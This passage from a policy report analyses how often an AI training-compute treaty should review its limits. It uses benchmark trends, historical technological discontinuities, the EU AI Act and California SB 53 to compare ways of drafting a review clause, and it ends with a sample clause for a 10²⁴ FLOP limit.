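Epoch AI's index showed no comparable jump over the same months. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend for 3 September at 165.3, with a band of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI later gave it a score of 167, which is 1.7 points above the trend, or about six weeks of progress (own calculation). This is a fairly good test because Epoch AI had not used Astra's score to fit the trend.

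Part of the apparent jumpiness comes from the way companies release models. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set records on the index, with a median of 52 days between records. On average, each beat the previous record by 2.2 points. Astra beat it by 4.5 points, but 86 days had passed since the previous record, and the trend would have added 3.3 points in that time (own calculations). The parties should therefore compare a new model with the trend on its release date, not with the previous record holder.

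Other indexes show the same steps. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* noted that the frontier had "changed hands again". GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. This happened eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, so others may be able to afford a new capability long before a treaty body can react to the jump.

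However, an average can hide a jump in one skill. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. It finds that models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. A treaty body that tracked the four axes separately could notice a leap in agentic capabilities that a single score would dilute. But the split is less certain than the single score, since four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently.

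The index may also understate a jump at the top of the range. OpenAI says that Astra's results on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, all 98% or higher, are at the limit of what these tests can measure.

However, high scores may overstate practical progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

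The evidence for a lasting change in the growth rate is better, at least for the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR considered explanations such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough. These might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted, because a one-off cause would have raised the level without changing the growth rate.

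METR published this on 5 November 2026, about 13 months after the acceleration began. A yearly review during those months would probably have used the old rate.

### When the choice of metric produces the jump

AI researchers have argued about sudden abilities since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. *Emergence* (2025) quotes the 2022 paper's criterion for tasks set in a prompt, that models guess at random up to a certain scale and then do far better.

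Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric could create sudden jumps in measured performance. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a metric such as exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, shows sharp jumps. The probability that a model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word) improves smoothly. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its chance of getting each one right rises from 60% to 90%, its exact-match score rises from 0.6% to 35% (own calculation).

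Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims to have found some. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. The models were small, so the finding may not apply to large ones.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two further replies. Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt.

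A treaty body can use both measures without settling this dispute. If a cyberattack has ten steps and fails unless all ten work, the all-or-nothing score describes the danger, and a jump in that score matters even if the success rate per step rose smoothly. The smooth measure is useful as a warning. Officials who saw the success rate per step go from 60% to 80% could expect trouble soon, even though the whole attack would still succeed only 11% of the time (own calculation).

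The size of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on the scale used. The table compares the increase in percentage points with the increase in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, and the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Score | Rise in points | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | 0.50% | – | – |
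| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 7 | 17-fold |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 22 | 5-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 33 | 4-fold |

The increases get larger in percentage points but smaller in odds, and the largest increase in odds happened while the score was still below 8%. Odds are only a rough scale for a set of games, and progress was fast by either measure, since the last two increases came within two months. But a treaty body that watched only the percentage would have taken little notice in early July, even though much of the change had already happened.

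### Discontinuities in other technologies

Researchers have also looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts, a research project, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It calls a jump of more than 10 years a moderate discontinuity and one of more than 100 years a large discontinuity. Discover, a science magazine, gives the example of early nuclear weapons, which represented a jump of about 6,000 years.

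AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found large discontinuities in 15 of the 38 trends it examined across 21 case studies. Many of these discontinuities depended on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a large discontinuity that was also a clear break with the past. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds five events with clear breaks of 10 to 100 years.

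The rate of 15 out of 38 comes from researchers who were looking for discontinuities, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that its cases are "heavily skewed" towards large ones for this reason. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a separate sample of 50 technologies. Twelve had a big discontinuity, but the post's guess is that only about four of the 50 (8%) would turn out to be large and robust on closer study, and it says even that may be too high.

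Neither study provides a number that the parties can use in their formula. Both count technologies that jumped at some point in their history, whereas the parties need the chance of a jump in the next year. The threshold for a discontinuity is also far too high for this purpose. The 16 months of progress that o1 gained would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, yet a jump of that size could make a compute limit or a list of capabilities obsolete. The historical record suggests that jumps of a century's progress are rare, but it provides very little evidence about jumps of a year or two.

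### How long a rule stays wrong

The parties can calculate how long a jump would leave them with the wrong rule, even if nobody can predict its date. A jump that is equally likely to come at any time comes, on average, halfway between two data cut-offs. The parties then wait T/2 for the next cut-off and L for the decision, so the rule stays wrong for an average of T/2 + L. In the worst case, the jump comes just after a cut-off and the rule stays wrong for T + L.

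The table is based on an average of one jump a year, each large enough to make the rule outdated. The last column shows the share of time the rule in force would be out of date (own calculations).

| Review interval (T) | Decision lag (L) | Average time wrong | Longest time wrong | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 62% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 52% |
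| 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months | 46% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 7 months | 13 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months | 28% |

Cutting the interval from 12 months to 6 saves three months on average, while cutting the lag from six months to one saves five. A treaty with yearly reviews and a one-month lag responds slightly sooner on average than one with quarterly reviews and a six-month lag. If the parties have limited political energy to prepare for jumps, they should probably work on the decision procedure first.

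The shares in the last column come from the standard formula for random events. If jumps happen at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With one jump expected a year, a yearly interval has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a half-yearly interval has a 39% chance. Reviewing more often doesn't make jumps less frequent, so two half-yearly intervals in a row still have a 63% chance of containing at least one between them.

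The rate of one jump a year is an assumption, and the right rate depends on the kind of jump. For overall capability, Epoch AI's index shows one clear jump, o1, between March 2023 and September 2026. One jump in three and a half years would imply a 25% chance of at least one during a yearly interval and 13% during a half-yearly one (own calculation), though a single event is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Jumps in single capabilities are more frequent, and several are likely each year if a treaty lists many capabilities.

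Companies may also time jumps to their advantage. A company that knows the data cut-off could hold back a strong model until the day after, to stay under the old rule for as long as possible. With yearly reviews and a six-month lag, a delay of a few weeks could give it 18 months under that rule. The treaty body could reduce this advantage by asking for test results on models that companies have trained but not yet released.

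The parties could instead reserve part of their tolerance for a jump. If they set aside one of the two doublings in a tolerance factor of 4, the formula becomes T = D × (log₂(k) − 1) − L. With a doubling time of 7 months and a six-month lag, the review interval falls from eight months to one. With a one-month lag, it falls from 13 months to six (own calculations). So a reserve is practical only if the parties decide quickly, and it still doesn't cover a jump of more than one doubling.

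### Triggers and fixed dates

A fixed interval therefore limits how long a jump can leave the parties exposed, but it can't respond when the jump happens. The parties could add a trigger, an event such as a record above Epoch AI's band that starts an extra review at once. With yearly reviews and a one-month lag, a trigger that worked perfectly would cut the average time under a wrong rule from seven months to one (own calculation). But someone has to detect the event, and the governments have to agree that it happened. Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real because METR's error interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Even a numerical trigger may not prevent disagreement. Anthropic has one for its own safeguards, the point at which AI lets it make two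 years of progress in one, and in August it said that it had not reached this point. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed is too close to that threshold to show clearly whether it has been reached. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed it, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Governments with opposing interests would find it even harder to agree.

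With a fixed date, the parties don't have to agree that something has gone wrong before a review can happen. A government that benefits from an outdated rule can dispute a test result for months, but it can't dispute that the review date has arrived. Scheduled reviews also catch changes too gradual to set off a trigger. If growth on Epoch AI's index sped up by 30%, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, record models would take about 16 months to rise above the top of the current band (own calculation). A yearly review would give the parties a chance to measure the new rate before then.

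## Writing the interval into the treaty

The wording of a review clause determines who can bring a review forward and who can delay one, so two treaties with the same twelve-month interval may work very differently.

### Four ways to draft the clause

The simplest clause fixes the number:

> The Parties shall review the limits in Annex A every 12 months, counted from one data cut-off to the next.

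Governments and companies can plan for these dates years ahead, and a legislature that ratifies the treaty knows what it is accepting. But the interval stays at 12 months even if growth speeds up. Changing it takes an amendment, which may need the consent of governments that prefer the slow schedule. The MIRI draft also uses a fixed interval, with a conference every three years.

A second kind of clause sets a maximum:

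> The Parties shall close the data for each review no later than 12 months after the previous data cut-off. Any five Parties may require an earlier cut-off by giving 60 days' notice.

The second sentence matters because the maximum will probably become the normal interval if nobody has the right to call an early review. The draft by Miotti and Wasil requires a review of the threshold "at least once per year", but its article on threshold revisions has no rule on who may call an extra one. Requiring five parties to call an early review lets a minority force one but stops a single government from calling one every month as a protest.

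The third kind recalculates the date from a published growth rate:

> The Technical Body shall publish the doubling time D every three months, using the method in Annex B. The data cut-off for the next review shall fall 2D − 6 months after the previous cut-off, but no sooner than 3 months and no later than 12 months after it.

This is the tolerance formula with a tolerance factor (k) of 4 and a decision lag (L) of six months. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 5, the interval shrinks from eight months to four without a vote (own calculation). The minimum is needed because the formula gives a negative interval when growth is very fast, and the maximum keeps a measured slowdown from delaying reviews indefinitely.

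If the shorter doubling time is published in month six, the formula sets the review for month four, which has already passed. The clause therefore needs a deadline for overdue reviews, such as 30 days. It should also set the lag as a fixed number. If it defined the lag as the time the last decision took, governments could change the date of the next review by negotiating faster or slower.

The fourth kind has two speeds:

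> The Technical Body shall review the numbers in Annex A every six months and may change them. A change takes effect after 30 days unless one-third of the Parties object. The Parties shall review the whole Agreement every five years.

The parties may disagree about what counts as changing a number. Lowering a limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly does, but redefining a FLOP could loosen or tighten the rule just as much. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. The two drafts may therefore not ban the same training runs, even though both start at 10²⁴. The treaty should define the unit in its main text, or at least require a stricter procedure for changing the definition than for changing the number.

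| Clause | Predictability | Speed when growth changes | Openness to dispute | Ease of ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | High | Slow, needs an amendment | Low | Easiest |
| Maximum | Fairly high | Depends on who can call an early review | Moderate, over whether to meet early | Easy |
| Formula | Low, within the minimum and maximum | Automatic, if the measurement is right | High, over the measurement | Hard |
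| Two speeds | High for dates, low for numbers | Fastest | Moderate, over what is technical | Hard, since governments hand over power |

These ratings are judgements, because no AI treaty has used any of the four options. Negotiators can combine the options, for instance by giving a two-speed treaty a maximum interval at each speed.

### The thirty-day power in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, normally proposes changes to technical definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. But where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the two countries approve it in the Executive Council.

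The Director-General's power to change the threshold can reduce the decision lag to the time it takes to measure progress and draft a new one. But the change expires after a month unless both governments agree to it. If they take six months to agree, the old threshold applies for the last five. Article III doesn't settle whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. A developer whose training run takes several months could pause it until the change expires, then resume.

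The draft gives the Director-General some independence. The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Since the council decides by consensus, presumably neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone. Either could block a second term, though, which gives the Director-General a reason to avoid displeasing either country.

### The EU's power without a date

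The European Union can change its compute threshold fairly quickly, but no law sets a schedule for considering a change. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the "systemic risk" category. The European Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

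The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it can adopt without passing a new law. Under the AI Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. If neither objects, the change enters into force. A change therefore normally takes three to six months, plus the time the Commission takes to prepare it. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

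The act's scheduled reviews are separate, and the European Commission's *Article 112* page lists them. The Commission checks the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices once a year. Reports on matters such as supervision and voluntary codes of conduct are due by August 2028 and then every three or four years. A report on the whole act is due by August 2029 and then every four years. None of these provisions mentions the compute threshold, though the report on the whole act could cover it.

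With no date set for updating the threshold, the Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states in September on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a threshold review among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models seemed likely to pass the threshold within months.

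The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July and did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. They also left Article 112 unchanged. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the amended text, still contains the power to change the threshold, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives that threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known training run used about 50 times that amount of compute (own calculation).

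The Omnibus did change the list of banned practices, which is reviewed yearly, by adding AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This is consistent with the idea that updating a number is easy to postpone when it has no review date, but it doesn't prove it, because the preamble also describes an urgent need to act against "nudification" apps.

### California's date without a power

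California requires regular reviews of the definitions in its AI law SB 53 but gives the reviewers no power to change them. The law, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, the state's Department of Technology must assess by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and then send recommendations to the Legislature. An analysis by the California State Assembly also describes the department's role as offering guidance.

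A law that the Legislature passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first report. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the report's number would by then be out of date by a factor of 5 (own calculation). According to the California State Assembly, amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have sped up the process by letting a state agency update the definition itself from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill.

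SB 53 includes a useful list of criteria for a good definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A compute limit meets the first criterion better than a capability limit, because developers can estimate FLOP in advance. Verifying even a compute limit requires inspectors or records that the developer can't easily falsify.

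### How to manipulate the growth rate

If the measured growth rate affects a limit or a review date, somebody will want to influence the measurement. Under a compute limit, a developer who wants fewer reviews benefits when algorithmic progress looks slow. Under a threshold for reporting frontier models, a developer benefits when the largest training runs seem to be growing quickly, because the parties will then raise the threshold.

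The simplest way to lower the measured rate of progress is to hide good models. Suppose training becomes 6 times as efficient each year for two years, a 36-fold gain, but for the last six months developers withhold any model more efficient than those already released. The treaty body then sees a 15-fold gain over the two years and estimates progress at 3.8-fold a year. With a tolerance factor of 4 and a one-month lag, the review interval becomes 11.4 months instead of 8.3 (own calculation).

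If developers always reveal their methods six months late, the body will still measure the right growth rate, but its data will be six months older than the official cut-off date. This effectively adds six months to the decision lag.

Developers can also misreport compute. If they claim that their newest models took twice as many FLOP as they did, the 36-fold gain looks 18-fold, and the review interval rises to 10.5 months (own calculation). The limit discourages this somewhat, since a developer who exaggerates might appear to have broken it. A developer who had broken the limit would want to understate its compute, which makes algorithmic progress look faster.

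Selective access is harder to detect. A company can give evaluators an early version of a model, too little time, or a restrictive setup like the one that lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. It can also refuse to let them publish inconvenient results.

Even when data are reported honestly, governments can argue over the fitting window, the period of data used to estimate the rate of progress. With a tolerance factor of 4 and a one-month lag, fits from METR's three starting years give review intervals of 11.9, 7.6 and 4.8 months (own calculation). The treaty should therefore fix the window in an annex, and any change should apply only from the review after next, so that governments have to choose a window before they know which one suits them.

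### Who should measure it

Developers have the best data but also the strongest reason to distort it. Independent groups such as METR have less at stake, but they depend on companies for access. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants third-party evaluators. Such evaluators would help, but a company that admits them voluntarily can still decide what they see.

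A treaty body with a legal right of access seems the best choice. Under the MIRI draft, a government has to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body can ask for saved copies of the model during training. Scher and colleagues expect this monitoring to keep the body "(somewhat) up to date" with any algorithmic progress made despite the research ban. The monitoring would also make it harder to hide a model or invent its compute figure. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, so the body could still miss new methods that researchers had tried only on small models.

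The EU already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office can also order companies to grant access and keep records for the AI systems it supervises directly.

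A treaty could borrow two smaller ideas from SB 53. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, so the state gets some information about models that are never released to the public. A developer that redacts a published safety document has to describe what kind of information is missing and why, and keep the full version for five years. If a treaty had the same rule, a later team could check an old growth estimate against the complete data.

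The people who estimate the growth rate should not also negotiate the limit. Three teams could make separate estimates from the same records, and the treaty could use the middle one. A government that controlled one team could then move the result only within the range between the other two teams' estimates.

### If the parties can't agree

A review clause also needs a default, and each possible default gives somebody a reason to block agreement.

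If the old limit stays in force when a review ends without agreement, governments that prefer a weak limit can keep it by waiting. With algorithmic progress of 6-fold a year and a one-month lag, the longest review interval that keeps drift within 4-fold is 8.3 months. If one review fails, the old limit stays in force until its data are 17.6 months old, by which time drift has reached 14-fold (own calculation). The MIRI draft has this default, because proposed changes fail if the Executive Council can't reach consensus. The same rule applies to emergency changes, so one veto is enough to restore the older, looser limit after thirty days. By contrast, an EU delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects.

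If an indexed rule continues, governments that want a stricter limit can wait without hurting their position, even when algorithmic progress has stopped and the limit is already stricter than necessary.

The rule could instead lapse if a review failed. The threat of having no rule might push governments to agree, but a government that wanted no limit could easily get its way by blocking the review. Alternatively, the permission to train models could lapse instead of the ban. For example, the limit could drop to 10²² FLOP until the parties agreed on a new one. Governments that wanted to train larger models would then have to negotiate, though any government that wanted a complete halt could get one by blocking the review. For most treaties, continuing an indexed rule down to a fixed minimum looks like the least risky default.

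### A clause for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and its parties choose a tolerance factor of 4. The table shows, in months, how long the limit takes to become wrong by that factor and the longest review interval this allows (own calculations). The indexed limit falls threefold a year.

| True rate of algorithmic progress | Fixed limit, total time | Review interval with 6-month / 1-month lag | Indexed limit, total time | Review interval with 6-month / 1-month lag |
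|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 15.1 | 9.1 / 14.1 | No error | – |
| 6 times a year | 9.3 | 3.3 / 8.3 | 24.0 | 18.0 / 23.0 |
| 10 times a year | 7.2 | 1.2 / 6.2 | 13.8 | 7.8 / 12.8 |
| 16 times a year | 6.0 | none / 5.0 | 9.9 | 3.9 / 8.9 |

With AI progress at 6-fold a year, cutting the lag to one month makes a fixed limit workable, with a review every eight months instead of every three. Indexing the limit to 3-fold yearly progress gives more room, even though that is half the true factor.

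A schedule of 4.2 times a year, midway between 3 and 6 in proportional terms, would do better still. It would take 48 months to be wrong by a factor of 4 at either rate (own calculation). But the slower schedule is probably easier to ratify, and it does less harm if the treaty succeeds in slowing research. These numbers support a clause like this:

> 1. No Party shall carry out or permit a training run above the limit. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP on [the date of the first data cut-off]. From that date it falls threefold each year, in monthly steps, until it reaches 10²³ FLOP.
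>
> 2. The Technical Body shall close the data for each review no later than 12 months after the previous data cut-off. Within one month it shall publish an estimate of algorithmic progress, using the method in Annex B.
>
> 3. Within five months of that publication, the Council shall decide on the limit and its rate of fall. The decision takes effect immediately.
>
> 4. If delay would create a security risk, the Technical Body may lower the limit immediately. The change lasts until the Council decides, but no longer than six months.
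>
> 5. If the Council does not decide in time, the existing schedule continues.
>
> 6. The Technical Body shall bring a review forward if it expects the limit to become more than four times too high or too low before the next decision takes effect.
>
> 7. The Parties shall review the whole Agreement every three years, including whether a limit in FLOP still serves its purpose.

With a 12-month interval and a six-month lag, the data behind a schedule are 18 months old on the schedule's last day. If algorithmic progress is 6-fold a year, the limit is by then 2.8 times too high, which is within the tolerance. The limit stays within the tolerance for progress of up to 7.6-fold a year. If the Technical Body uses its emergency power as soon as it has an estimate, the lag falls to one month and the maximum rises to 10.8-fold a year, slightly above Epoch AI's best guess (own calculations).

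The limit starts to fall at the data cut-off, not when the treaty or a new decision enters into force. If it started to fall six months after the cut-off, it would be 1.7 times too high from its first day, even if the parties had predicted algorithmic progress perfectly (own calculation).

The emergency power lasts up to six months instead of thirty days so that the old limit doesn't return while the Council is still deciding. Giving an unelected official this much power may be the hardest part to ratify. The official can only lower the limit, which should reassure governments that worry about safety, but not those that worry about their companies.

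The minimum of 10²³ FLOP keeps the compute limit from falling below what inspectors can detect. By the estimates in the MIRI draft, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about ten weeks to reach that level. The schedule reaches the minimum after 25 months, so the clause stops lowering the limit if a deadlock lasts longer than that. If progress is 6-fold a year and one review fails, the limit will be about 9 times too high after 30 months. A fixed limit would be 88 times too high by then (own calculations).

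Some legislatures will reject both the automatic schedule and the emergency power. Their governments could still have yearly reviews with a six-month lag if they accepted a stricter limit from the start. With sixfold progress a year, drift reaches 14.7 in 18 months. A fixed limit of 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore allow no more capability on its last day than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after fourfold drift (own calculation). This version is the easiest to explain to a parliament, but it bans more training runs on the first day.
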